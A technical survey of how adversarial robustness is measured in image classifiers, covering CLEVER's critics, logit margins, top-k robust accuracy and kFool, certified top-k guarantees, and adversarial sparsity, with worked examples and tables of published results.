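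Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The function rounds each colour value up to one of 255 levels, which hardly affects the picture. Its gradient is zero except at the jumps, where a random point almost never lands, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and rates the network as extremely robust.

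CLEVER assumes that the network's outputs have no jumps, and the staircase violates this assumption. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which satisfies it. The ramps can be so narrow that the samples will almost certainly miss them. He added that rounding turns every function on a digital computer into a staircase, so no real network strictly meets the assumption.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), the developers' reply, argues that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and samples over a region large enough to extend beyond small patches where the gradient is useless. For a staircase function, the paper substitutes a smooth function when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did to break thermometer encoding.

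This reply works for a staircase that the evaluator knows about, but Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER could give reasonable estimates in that case. His concern was that CLEVER gives no warning when something has gone wrong, and the reply doesn't remove that concern.

On networks small enough to check, CLEVER's estimates of K are usually good. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared them with results from a guaranteed method and found them about 1% too low on average. For one network, however, CLEVER estimated K at about 127 at a single point in training and below 4 at every other point. The guaranteed method confirmed that the 127 was wrong. Such an error would make the network look about 30 times less robust than it is.

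An attack can show that a CLEVER score is too high, for example by succeeding at 1/255 on an image with a score of 3/255. This check takes little effort on undefended models, where attacks succeed easily.

### Margin consistency

Clean margins may still show which images are closest to failing within a single model, because all of its logits share one scale. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if its margins and distances put every pair of images in the same order:

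d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂)

Here m is the gap between the model's two highest logits, which equals the logit margin for correctly classified images. The paper proves that a model has this property exactly when, for every budget, some margin threshold perfectly separates the vulnerable images from the rest.

They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely the order of images by margin matches their order by distance in real models. This correlation is the share of image pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They tested 32 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using distances from the FAB attack. For 30 of them, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.86. At 0.86, the margin orders 93% of pairs correctly.

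The other two models had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, which correspond to about 64% and 72% of pairs. A margin threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable images at 8/255 would also flag more than 80% of the robust ones on these two models, compared with between 12% and 33% on the other 30. The two exceptions were trained with methods that try to enlarge the distances directly. One of them has 63.89% robust accuracy, higher than most of the others, so a robust model isn't necessarily margin-consistent.

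A small K doesn't guarantee consistency either. If K is 1 and two images have distances of 1 and 2, their margins can't exceed 1 and 2, but they could be 0.9 and 0.5.

Ngnawé and colleagues also use consistency to save computing time. They attack 500 random images, find the margin threshold that best matches the result, and count how many of the 10,000 test images are correctly classified with margins above it. This gives accurate estimates of robust accuracy for the consistent models. But they have to find the threshold again for each model, because a margin of 5 can correspond to 1/255 on one model and 10/255 on another even when both have a correlation of 1.

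All of these models had substantial robust accuracy, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues' caution about distances applies to models with no robust accuracy. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), a paper on diagnosing lung cancer from tissue images, states flatly that distances lack interpretive value in models without adversarial training.

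Sorting images by whether they survive an attack isn't useful at a budget where every image fails. Distances can still compare two models that both fail on every image at the same budget, because they allow comparison across budgets. Sorting becomes useful again at a budget equal to the model's median distance, where half of the images fail and half survive.

There seems to be no published test, even from 2025 or 2026, of whether margins track distances in undefended models. There is some reason to expect a weaker relationship. Ngnawé and colleagues warn about neural collapse, which can occur when training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly. The network's internal representations of all images in a class then become nearly identical, which may erase the differences that carry information about distance. A test would be easy to run, because minimum-norm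 attacks work well on ordinary networks.

### Margins after an attack

Two models can both have zero accuracy at 8/255 while their average margins on attacked images are −2 and −20. The attack's settings alone can produce a gap like this, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the second model is weaker.

An ℓ∞ attack with steps of 0.5 and a budget of 2 lowers the margin of the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) by 3.5 per step. From a starting value of 5, the margin falls to 1.5, −2, −5.5 and then −9, where the budget runs out. For the same classifier and budget, the reported margin is therefore −2 if the attack stops at the first error, −5.5 if it is limited to three steps, and −9 if it uses the whole budget.

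Minimum-norm attacks end almost exactly on the decision boundary, so their final margins are close to zero however robust the model is. For most of Ngnawé and colleagues' models, 99% of the images FAB produced had a gap of less than 0.2 between the two highest logits.

The measured margin also depends on the loss the attack maximises. APGD continues after the first error and keeps the image with the highest loss, which need not be the one with the lowest margin. Suppose it finds two images that a three-class model misclassifies. On the first, the logits are 20 for the wrong class, 5 for the true class and 0 for the third class. On the second, they are 3 for the wrong class, 0 for the true class and 1 for the third class. The margins are −15 and −3, so an attack that maximises the negative margin keeps the first image. The DLRs are 0.75 and 1, so an attack that maximises the DLR keeps the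 second.

A comparison between two models' attacked margins needs at least these conditions:

- The images are the same, and both models classify all of them correctly before the attack.
- The norm, the budget, the loss and the number of random starts are the same.
- The attack returns the lowest margin it has found, not the first error or the last step.
- Doubling the number of steps barely changes the margins of either model.
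- Neither model shows signs of gradient masking.
- The logits are on a common scale, for example after dividing by each model's average clean margin.

The margins at a budget of 8/255 show how badly each model fails there, but not how small a perturbation is enough to make it fail. One model's margin might fall below zero at 1/255 and stay near −1 up to 8/255. Another's might stay positive until 6/255 and then drop to −10. The second model withstands much larger perturbations but has the worse margin at 8/255.

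If the network's slope is limited so that the margin changes by at most K per unit of perturbation, a perturbation of size ε can't reduce a clean margin of m below m − Kε. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this limit to detect attacks, because a small perturbation that fools the model has to leave the image near the decision boundary.

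If the margin fell in a straight line as the budget grew, the clean and attacked margins would together give the distance:

distance = ε × clean margin / (clean margin − attacked margin)

For the linear classifier, this is 2 × 5/(5 + 9), or 5/7, and the scale of the logits cancels. Real networks aren't linear, so an evaluator would have to attack at several budgets to see where the margin crosses zero, which is the same as searching for the minimal distance.

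Unlike an accuracy of zero, an attacked margin can also fall further under a stronger attack.

### When large margins stop the attack

A large clean margin can make an attack fail even when a small perturbation would fool the model. The cross-entropy gradient has one term per class. The true class's term is multiplied by 1 minus its probability, and every other class's term is multiplied by that class's probability. As the margin grows, all these factors approach zero.

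With two classes and a margin of 20, the wrong class's probability is about two in a billion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the true class's probability to exactly 1, so its term disappears from the gradient. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient entries, so it could still work with a tiny gradient, but a gradient with missing terms can have the wrong signs. At still larger margins, every gradient entry becomes zero.

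Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence for which nearly all gradient entries were zero and PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any of the model's answers, was enough to make the attack work much better.

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found the same problem in undefended networks. Large weights inflate the margins, and ordinary training doesn't necessarily keep the weights small. Many of the images on which their attacks failed had a loss below 0.00000001. They attacked these images again, this time aiming for the second most likely class, which makes the loss large enough to give a usable gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 4/255 for three CIFAR-10 networks trained without a penalty on large weights. Batch normalisation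 is a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 84.75 | 19.50 | 10.79 | 2.55 | 1.68 |
| Simple with batch normalisation | 87.09 | 28.66 | 9.93 | 6.26 | 0.10 |
| WideResNet | 91.65 | 21.90 | 11.34 | 0.02 | 0 |

The network with batch normalisation looks more robust than the simple one under both attacks before the correction, but is less robust under both afterwards. Too few attempts don't explain the original figures, because the uncorrected attacks with random starts had as many attempts as the corrected ones.

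The problem can also create false trends. Lee and Chandrakasan compared networks of different widths (numbers of units per layer) under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. The network 16 times as wide as the narrowest was 10.14 points more accurate. Correcting for vanishing loss and abrupt changes in the gradient reduced the difference to 0.41 points. By contrast, the same corrections lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet under PGD by less than one point.

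Attacking the margin directly largely avoids vanishing gradients, because the margin's gradient is the difference between the gradients of two logits and doesn't shrink as the margin grows. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle still mask the gradient.

### Margins across 1,344 models

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of margins as a measure of robustness, *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models with different designs and training methods, computed a range of measures for each model on its training images, and checked which measures correlated with the robust generalisation gap. This gap is a model's accuracy on attacked training images minus its accuracy on attacked test images.

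The average margin on training images attacked with ten-step PGD, computed from probabilities rather than logits, had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the gap, the highest of all the measures. On clean training images, the correlation was only 0.24. Models with larger margins on attacked training images tended to have a larger gap, meaning they lost more accuracy on new images. Some models withstood PGD on every training image, but none withstood it on more than 65% of test images.

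These results don't show that large margins make a model less robust. A model with a large gap can still be more accurate under attack than a model with no gap. For example, an undefended model that fails on nearly all attacked images has almost no gap. Kim and colleagues' settings imply that 192 of the 1,344 models had ordinary training, and these probably account for part of the 0.79 correlation. When they computed the correlation separately for each training method, it averaged 0.59 and varied widely.

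Among models with similar cross-entropy on attacked training images, the correlation fell to 0.13, so the margin added little information beyond the loss. Kim and colleagues also cite work in which ordinary adversarial training and TRADES produced similar robustness but very different margins. They warn against calling one model better than another based on this kind of measure.

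## Top-k accuracy and the rank of the true class

A negative logit margin shows that at least one wrong class scores higher than the true class, but not whether there is one such class or nine hundred. Top-k accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the k highest-scoring classes. It can therefore stay above zero after ordinary accuracy, which is top-1 accuracy, has reached zero. Under attack the definition becomes:

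top-k robust accuracy at ε = the share of test images whose true class stays among the k highest-scoring classes for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The top-k margin compares the true class with a lower-placed rival:

top-k margin = the logit of y − the k-th highest logit among the other classes

The top-k margin is the true class's logit minus the kth-largest logit among the other classes. It is positive as long as the true class is in the top k, and for k = 1 it is the ordinary logit margin. If the true class has a logit of 4 and the others have 7, 5, 3 and 1, the margins for k = 1, 2 and 3 are −3, −1 and 1, so the true class is third.

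The chance level for top-5 accuracy depends on the number of classes. A random list of five classes contains the true class 50% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only 0.5% of the time on ImageNet, which has a thousand. A classifier that lists the same five classes for every image therefore has 50% top-5 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation budget. A top-5 accuracy of 40% under attack is worse than this classifier on CIFAR-10 but 80 times chance on ImageNet.

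### Attacks that only target the first choice

The main mistake with this measure is to run an ordinary attack and then compute top-5 accuracy on the resulting images. An ordinary attack is designed to change the top prediction and may stop once it succeeds. If every image ends up with a wrong class scoring 5.0 and the true class second at 4.9, top-1 accuracy is 0% and top-5 accuracy is 100%. The 100% is very weak evidence of top-5 robustness, because the attack was not designed to push the true class out of the top five.

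DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that treats the network as linear near the image and moves straight to the closest decision boundary. In *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) ran it on a CIFAR-10 network. It changed the predicted class on 100% of images, but the originally predicted class stayed in the top five on all of them.

Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, measured both accuracies for a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The attacks in the table are all versions of FGSM, and the figures are in per cent:

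| Attack's goal | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.25 | 84.98 |
| Any wrong class | 16.72 | 64.06 |
| A random class | 0.10 | 9.30 |
| The class the network found least likely | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The last two rows are for the same network and differ only in the attacker's goal. Top-1 accuracy is practically zero in both, but top-5 accuracy is 13 times higher in one than in the other. If these were results for two models, a reader would probably conclude that one was more robust.

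Untargeted attacks mostly promote classes that already ranked near the top. When untargeted FGSM changed this network's prediction, the new prediction was the class originally ranked second 41% of the time and a class originally ranked second to fifth 74% of the time.

### Why a larger loss doesn't solve the problem

Letting an attack continue after the first error helps only if the attack's loss depends on the true class's rank. Cross-entropy can grow without limit while the true class stays second. Suppose an attack compares two perturbed versions of an image. In the first, one wrong class has a logit of 24, the true class has 4 and eight other classes have 0, so the cross-entropy is about 20. In the second, the true class has 0 and all nine wrong classes have 1, so the true class is last but the cross-entropy is only 3.2. An attack that maximises cross-entropy keeps the first version,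 in which the true class is second.

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem through the gradient. In its example, three classes have logits of 1 (the true class), 0.2 and −1.2. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to these logits is (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07), so it raises the runner-up about four times as strongly as the third class. Once the runner-up has nearly all the probability, the gradient is close to (−1, 1, 0). It still lowers the true class, which may then fall below other classes, but it no longer raises any class except the leader.

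Their alternative subtracts from the cross-entropy its average over all possible labels. The softmax terms cancel, which leaves a very simple loss:

relative cross-entropy = the average logit − the true class's logit

The gradient of this loss in the example is (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33), which raises both wrong classes equally. On the two ten-class images above, the loss is −1.2 and 0.9, so the attack now keeps the image on which the true class is last. Zhang and colleagues report that this loss pushes the true class much further down than the usual losses do. However, the loss can still be high when the true class is second. If the leading logit on the first image rose from 24 to 104, it would raise the average logit and bring the loss to 6.8 without changing the true class's rank.

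An attack meant to test top-k robustness should therefore lower the top-k margin, or at least use that margin to decide which image to keep. For k = 5, the margins of the two original images are 4 and −1. The first image's margin stays at 4 no matter how high its largest logit rises.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest reporting the true class's rank after the attack, which covers every k. If the rank is 20, the attack has succeeded for k = 10 and failed for k = 30. At a given budget, the perturbation that pushes the true class furthest down is the worst case for every k. Two models with zero top-1 accuracy might have median ranks of 2 and 400. However, an attack only finds a lower bound on the worst rank, and that bound can be loose. When Zhang and colleagues transferred adversarial images from one ImageNet network to others, 20 attack steps of size 1/255 gave an average rank of about 15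 out of 1,000, and a larger step size raised it to about 40.

### kFool

Lowering the top-k margin directly means chasing one rival class at a time, and a move towards one decision boundary can be a move away from another. Tursynbek and colleagues designed kFool, an extension of DeepFool, to approach k boundaries together. It works as follows in the ℓ2 norm:

1. Take the k highest-scoring wrong classes.
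2. For each one, compute the true class's lead over it and the gradient of that lead. The lead divided by the gradient's length is the estimated distance to the boundary with that class.
3. Divide each gradient by its length and add the results. Call the sum w. A move against w reduces the total of the k distances fastest.
4. Add up the k distances. Call the total f. Change the image by −(f/‖w‖²)·w.
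5. Repeat from the new image until the true class has left the top k.

Suppose k is 2 and the boundaries are at right angles, each at distance 1. Then w is (1, 1), f is 2, and the perturbation is (−1, −1), which reaches both boundaries at once. If the distances are 1 and 2 instead, f is 3 and the perturbation is (−1.5, −1.5). It goes 0.5 past the first boundary but stops 0.5 short of the second, so the true class ranks second and is still in the top two.

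On a linear classifier, the method would be stuck here, because the signed distances of −0.5 and 0.5 add up to zero and the next step has length zero. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the distances rarely cancel exactly, and kFool succeeded on more than 99% of images. The example also shows that kFool's perturbations may not be the smallest possible. Continuing in the same direction to (−2, −2) would take a perturbation of length 2.83, while (−1, −2) reaches both boundaries with a length of 2.24.

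The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which each attack pushed the originally predicted class out of the top one and out of the top five. Tursynbek and colleagues chose an FGSM perturbation size that would change the top prediction on about 90% of images.

| Attack | Out of the top 1 | Out of the top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100 | 0 |
| FGSM | 89.19 | 43.67 |
| kFool, k = 3 | 100 | 5.02 |
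| kFool, k = 5 | 100 | 99.58 |

kFool with k = 3 leaves the class in the top five on 95% of images, so even a top-k attack is only good for the k it was built for. FGSM looks better than kFool with k = 3 in the last column, but its perturbations were about nine times as large in the ℓ∞ norm.

They also compared kFool with a top-k version of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's C&W attack, which reduces the margin and the perturbation's size together. On ImageNet with k = 5, both attacks succeeded on more than 99.8% of images. kFool took 0.68 seconds per image and the C&W version took 33.3 seconds, but the C&W perturbations were about half the size (0.22% of the image's ℓ2 length, against 0.43%). The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar. kFool is therefore good for checking quickly whether a model's top-k accuracy holds up under attack, but worse for measuring how small a successful perturbation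 can be.

### How the distance grows with k

Let dₖ be the size of the smallest perturbation that pushes an image's true class out of the top k. A perturbation that pushes the true class out of the top five also pushes it out of the top four, so d₄ can't be larger than d₅. In general, dₖ can't fall as k grows, and so neither can top-k robust accuracy. If an attack finds a smaller perturbation for k = 5 than for k = 1, the k = 1 attack has failed to find the smallest perturbation.

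For weak models, the important measure is how much larger a perturbation must be to push the true class out of the top k than out of first place. In the ℓ∞ norm, kFool's perturbations were on average 2.7 times as large as DeepFool's on CIFAR-10 with k = 3, and 2.75 times as large on ImageNet with k = 5. The undefended ResNet-56 that Dong and colleagues tested had a median distance of about 0.5/255. If the CIFAR-10 ratio applied to it, perturbations of about 1.4/255 would push the true class out of the top three for half of its images.

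This rough estimate suggests that top-3 accuracy would also be close to zero at 8/255. Switching from top-1 to top-k accuracy probably has about the same effect as testing at a budget two or three times smaller. It separates models whose top-1 accuracy has only just reached zero, but does little to separate models that reached zero at much smaller budgets.

Tursynbek and colleagues also ran kFool with k = 5 on ImageNet models that other researchers had adversarially trained at different strengths. Adversarial training increased the size of the perturbations needed for k = 5 as well, although the training had used only top-1 attacks.

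### Ordered attacks

An attacker can also try to control the model's whole top-k list. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) introduced attacks in which the attacker chooses an ordered list of k wrong classes and succeeds only if the model's top k match it exactly. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) extended such attacks to lists of 20 classes.

Because a network's last layer is linear, each requirement of the form "class A ranks above class B" is a linear inequality in the space of that layer's inputs. At each step, the attack finds the closest point in that space that satisfies all the inequalities by solving a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem. It then changes the image slightly to move the layer's inputs towards that point.

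With longer lists, attacks succeed rarely enough to show differences between undefended ImageNet networks that fail almost every time when the list has one class. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent, with 60 steps per attack, on images that the networks classify correctly. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | 10 classes in order | 20 classes in order |
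|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.82 | 25.46 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.60 | 91.84 |
| ViT-B | 84.80 | 59.64 |

These success rates are a good test of an attack but give little information about how robust a model is. ViT-B looks the most robust with a list of 10 classes and ResNet-50 with a list of 20, so the ranking depends on the length of the list. It also depends on the effort put into the attack. When Paniagua and colleagues repeated the 10-class attack with nine settings of the trade-off between success and perturbation size, its success rate on ViT-B rose to 98.02%. An ordered attack that counts as a failure may also have removed the true class from the top k and only put the other classes in the wrong order.

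### Certified top-k accuracy

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first guarantees for top-k predictions. Their smoothed classifier returns the k classes that win the largest shares of the votes on noisy copies of the image. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a perturbation of ℓ2 size R has limited effects on these shares:

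- It can reduce the true class's share from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ).
- It can raise the combined share of a group of rivals from s to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + R/σ).

The true class can leave the top k only if at least k other classes match or exceed its share. For any t from 1 to k, the smallest share among the k strongest other classes can't exceed the average share of the t weakest of them. If the highest possible value of that average is below the true class's lowest possible share, the true class stays in the top k. The certified radius is the largest R for which this condition holds for some t.

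For example, suppose the true class gets 40% of the votes, one wrong class gets 45%, and three others get 5% each. There is no certificate for k = 1, because a wrong class already has more votes than the true class. For k = 2, the second-strongest wrong class has 5%. With t = 1, the limits are equal when Φ⁻¹(0.40) − R/σ = Φ⁻¹(0.05) + R/σ, which gives R ≈ 0.70σ. At σ = 0.5, no perturbation smaller than about 0.35 can push the true class below second place.

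The table gives the certified accuracies of Jia and colleagues at an ℓ2 size of 0.5, in per cent:

| Dataset | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 46.6 | – | 57.8 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 67.2 | – |

Part of the gain from top-1 to top-3 accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from chance. A classifier with 45.2% top-1 accuracy that chose its second and third classes at random would reach about 57% top-3 accuracy, so only about 10 of the 22 extra points reflect useful information. On ImageNet, choosing four more classes at random would add only 0.2 points, so chance explains almost none of the 16-point gain.

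*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the noise with random deletion to defend against attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount. The classifier votes on many copies of the picture, each keeping only a small random selection of pixels, so most copies contain none of the changed ones. This method certified 69.2% top-3 accuracy on ImageNet against changes to any five pixels, compared with only 9.0% from converting the earlier ℓ2 guarantee to this setting.

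*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a test for attackers who can cover part of the image with a patch. For each position of the patch, the test counts the wrong classes whose highest possible score reaches the true class's lowest possible score. If the count is below k for every position, the true class stays in the top k. The count can be too high, because several classes may each be able to reach that score but not all at once.

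*RobustMask* (2025) applies the idea to search engines, where an attacker rewords a document to move it up the results. It certifies a ranking if no document from below the top K can be moved into the top K this way. The image certificates instead guarantee that the true class stays in the top K.

### Letting the model return a set

Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, object that Jia and colleagues' guarantee depends on knowing the true class, which is unknown when a model is in use. An evaluator with a labelled test set does know it. A guarantee could instead require that the set of the k highest-scoring classes never changes, but this can be stricter than ordinary robustness. Suppose three classes have logits of 10, 4 and 3.9, and a perturbation can change each by at most 1. The top class can't change, but the second and third can swap places, which changes the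 top-2 set.

Their relaxed top-K robustness requires only that the top-k set is stable for some k up to K. The image above passes with k = 1. An image with logits of 10, 9.5 and 3 passes with k = 2, because the top two classes can swap places but the third can't overtake either of them. They certify this with Lipschitz bounds, and count an image as correct if its true class is in the certified set. At a radius of 0.141 on CIFAR-100, certified accuracy was 28.1% under the ordinary definition and 36.0% with K = 5.

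The relaxation suits images that have more than one reasonable label. Each satellite picture in the EuroSAT dataset has one of ten labels, but a picture labelled "highway" may also show a river or a field. An ordinary certified model could not certify 39% of the highway pictures. A relaxed model with K = 3 certified 72% of those, often with label sets like "highway" and "annual crop".

Leino and Fredrikson also propose a stricter version, affinity robustness, where the classes in a set must belong to a group approved in advance. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five related classes. Allowing only sets within these groups gave 32.3% certified accuracy, about halfway between the other two figures.

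### How bad the wrong label is

Grouping the classes also makes it possible to score how serious an error is, which top-5 accuracy and the minimal distance ignore. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats an error as severe if the wrong label belongs to a different coarse class from the true one. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) arranges the labels in a tree and reports the average size of the mistake alongside accuracy. One could, for example, measure the size of a mistake by counting the levels from the true label up to the smallest group that contains both labels.

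The severity of mistakes can still differ between two models that are wrong on every attacked image. But like top-5 accuracy, severity can be misleading under an ordinary attack, which often promotes the original runner-up. That class is likely to be similar to the true one, so the mistakes look mild even if severe ones were just as easy to cause. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* therefore includes three attacks designed to cause large semantic errors as well as misclassification. An evaluator could also measure the smallest perturbation that produces a label outside the true coarse class. This perturbation can't be smaller than the smallest one that causes any misclassification. If it is much larger, the model's mistakes at small budgets are mostly mild.

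### When a place in the top k is enough

Top-k robustness is a sensible target when users see all k results, as with search engines, recommendation systems, and image-recognition services that return several labels for a picture. It also suits datasets like ImageNet, where the choice between nearly identical classes may not matter.

Top-k accuracy with k > 1 is the wrong measure for a system that acts on its first choice. If a car's software classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, it doesn't help that "stop sign" came second with a score of 4.9 against 5.0. For such a system, 0% top-1 accuracy means that every decision is wrong, even if top-5 accuracy is 100%.

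### Recovering a true class in second place

If attacks usually leave the true class second, a defender might try to recover it. Li and colleagues tried this by recording which original classes an attack tended to turn into each wrong class, then using the record to guess the original class of new attacked images. Against untargeted FGSM on ResNet-50, the guesses were right 16.30% of the time, compared with about 0.3% by chance. When the attack chose its wrong class at random, the guesses were right 0.31% of the time, so an attacker who expects this defence can defeat it by picking targets at random.

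*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) describes trying to undo an attack by attacking the image a second time. PGD fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on 2,908 of the 8,492 test images it had initially classified correctly. A second attack, against the wrong answers, returned 1,928 of the 2,908 (66%) to the true class. But it also made the model misclassify 2,551 of the 5,584 images on which PGD had failed. Using the second attack on every image would therefore reduce the number classified correctly from 5,584 to 4,961. To improve accuracy, the defender has to know which images PGD succeeded on, or use a gentler second attack.

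The attacker in that experiment didn't anticipate a second attack. An attacker who did could search for perturbations that survive it, as the adaptive attacks on ATAC did. A simpler rule, such as "if the image looks attacked, answer with the second choice", fails if the attacker pushes the true class into third place or makes an image that doesn't look attacked.

Any rule that picks its answer from the model's top k classes can be right only when the true class is among them, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the model's top-k robust accuracy. For undefended networks this limit is near zero, since kFool removed the original class from the top five on 99.84% of ImageNet images. But if a certified model guarantees that the true class stays in the top five on 62.8% of images, a person or a slower program that checks the five candidates could in principle be right on all of those images, provided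 the perturbation doesn't also fool the checker.

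## How many perturbations succeed

Robust accuracy and the minimal distance both depend on whether a successful perturbation exists, not on how many there are. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) imagine a defence that removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every image. An attack can still use one of the remaining 1%, so robust accuracy is 0%, the same as with no defence. Other researchers would call the defence broken. A defence that fully protected one image in ten and did nothing for the others would score 10%.

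### What a partial defence is worth

One objection to counting successful perturbations is that attackers don't pick them at random. PGD follows the gradient, and if the gradient leads to the 1% of successful perturbations that remain, removing the other 99% makes little difference. An attacker with a copy of the model then needs at most a few extra gradient steps.

Olivier and Raj reply that perturbations may be harder to craft in the real world than on research datasets. Someone who has to print a picture and hold it up to a camera, for example, can't control every colour value. Such an attacker can use only some of the perturbations within the budget, and if few perturbations succeed, it's possible that none of the usable ones do. This is reasonable, but it depends on which perturbations still succeed. If the 1% that do are easy to print, the defence won't stop this attacker either.

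They also suggest that partial defences could be combined. If two defences remove different perturbations, an image might be safe with both in place, even though each defence scores 0% on its own.

To test any of this, an evaluator needs to estimate how common successful perturbations are. Olivier and Raj do this by using a strong attack and limiting where it may search. Random sampling doesn't work because successful perturbations are far too rare on most images, and gradient masking makes counting the successes of a weak attack such as FGSM unreliable.

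### Adversarial sparsity

Adversarial sparsity is how large a randomly placed region of the allowed perturbations must be, on average, to contain a successful one. A higher sparsity means successful perturbations are harder to come across.

For ℓ2 perturbations, the region is a cone around a random direction u:

sparsity = the average, over random u, of the smallest angle α at which some δ with ‖δ‖ = ε, no more than α away from u, gives f(x + δ) ≠ y

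The angle is in radians and lies between 0 and π. If only one perturbation succeeded, the average would be π/2, or about 1.57, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A sparsity of 0.18 is about 10 degrees, so the attacker can start from nearly any direction and find a successful perturbation within 10 degrees.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the evaluator first moves every colour value up or down at random by the full budget. The evaluator then lets the attacker choose the direction of one more value at a time, in random order. Sparsity is the average number of values the attacker controls when the attack first succeeds.

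Suppose a picture has only four values and the single successful perturbation is (−, +, +, +). The random start is (+, +, −, +), which has the wrong sign on values 1 and 3. If the evaluator frees value 3 and then value 1, the attack succeeds with two values freed. If the order is 2, 4, 1, 3, the attack succeeds only when all four are free.

Both versions consider only perturbations that use the whole budget. Olivier and Raj justify this by noting that PGD's perturbations nearly always do.

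### The binary search

Nobody can check every perturbation in a cone, so the evaluator runs PGD inside it. After each PGD update, the attack measures the angle between the perturbation and u. If the angle exceeds α, the attack shrinks the perturbation's component perpendicular to u until the perturbation is back inside the cone. In ℓ∞, the attack resets every value that isn't free.

The evaluator finds the smallest successful α by a binary search between 0 and π. Suppose the smallest successful α is 0.18. The attack succeeds at 1.571, 0.785, 0.393 and 0.196, then fails at 0.098, 0.147 and 0.172, then succeeds at 0.184. After ten rounds, the remaining range is 0.003 wide.

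With 100 directions, ten rounds and 20 PGD steps per round, one image takes 20,000 gradient steps. Olivier and Raj report that this takes a few seconds on a CIFAR-10 network, because one graphics card can process many directions at once. The standard deviation of the result across directions is below 0.022, so 100 directions are enough to estimate an image's sparsity to within about 0.004.

### How sparsity relates to the minimal distance

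For a linear classifier, ℓ2 sparsity contains almost the same information as the minimal distance. Suppose an image is at distance d from the decision boundary and the budget is ε. A perturbation of size ε succeeds if it moves the image at least d towards the boundary, so its angle with the shortest path to the boundary can be at most arccos(d/ε). A random direction is nearly perpendicular to that path. The attacker therefore has to turn by about

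π/2 − arccos(d/ε) = arcsin(d/ε)

At a budget of 0.5, a sparsity of 0.18 corresponds to a distance of about 0.09.

In the same geometry, a 99% reduction in successful perturbations can mean little for an image with 3,072 values. At a sparsity of 0.180, about one perturbation in 10²³ succeeds, yet PGD finds one easily because the gradient points straight at the boundary. Moving the boundary back until a hundredth as many succeed increases the minimal distance by about 4% and raises the sparsity to 0.188. If the defence in the thought experiment worked this way, it would be fair to call it broken.

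Sparsity adds information beyond the minimal distance when the decision boundary is strongly curved. In the linear example, the successful perturbations fill a cone that includes directions up to about 80 degrees from the shortest path. A network with the same minimal distance might have a cone that reaches only 5 degrees from that path, and so a sparsity of about 85 degrees, or 1.48 radians. Olivier and Raj mention this possibility but don't report minimal distances alongside their sparsities, so it's unclear how often the two measures give conflicting results on real networks.

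### CIFAR-10 models with zero accuracy

Olivier and Raj measured sparsity for a range of ResNet-18 classifiers that all had 0% accuracy under attack. The budgets were 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ2 sparsity | ℓ∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88 | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| Feature squeezing | 87.8 | 0.178 | 60.1 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1 | 0.161 | 80.9 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74 | 0.147 | 77.7 |
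| Feature squeezing and spatial smoothing | 74.5 | 0.174 | 86.6 |
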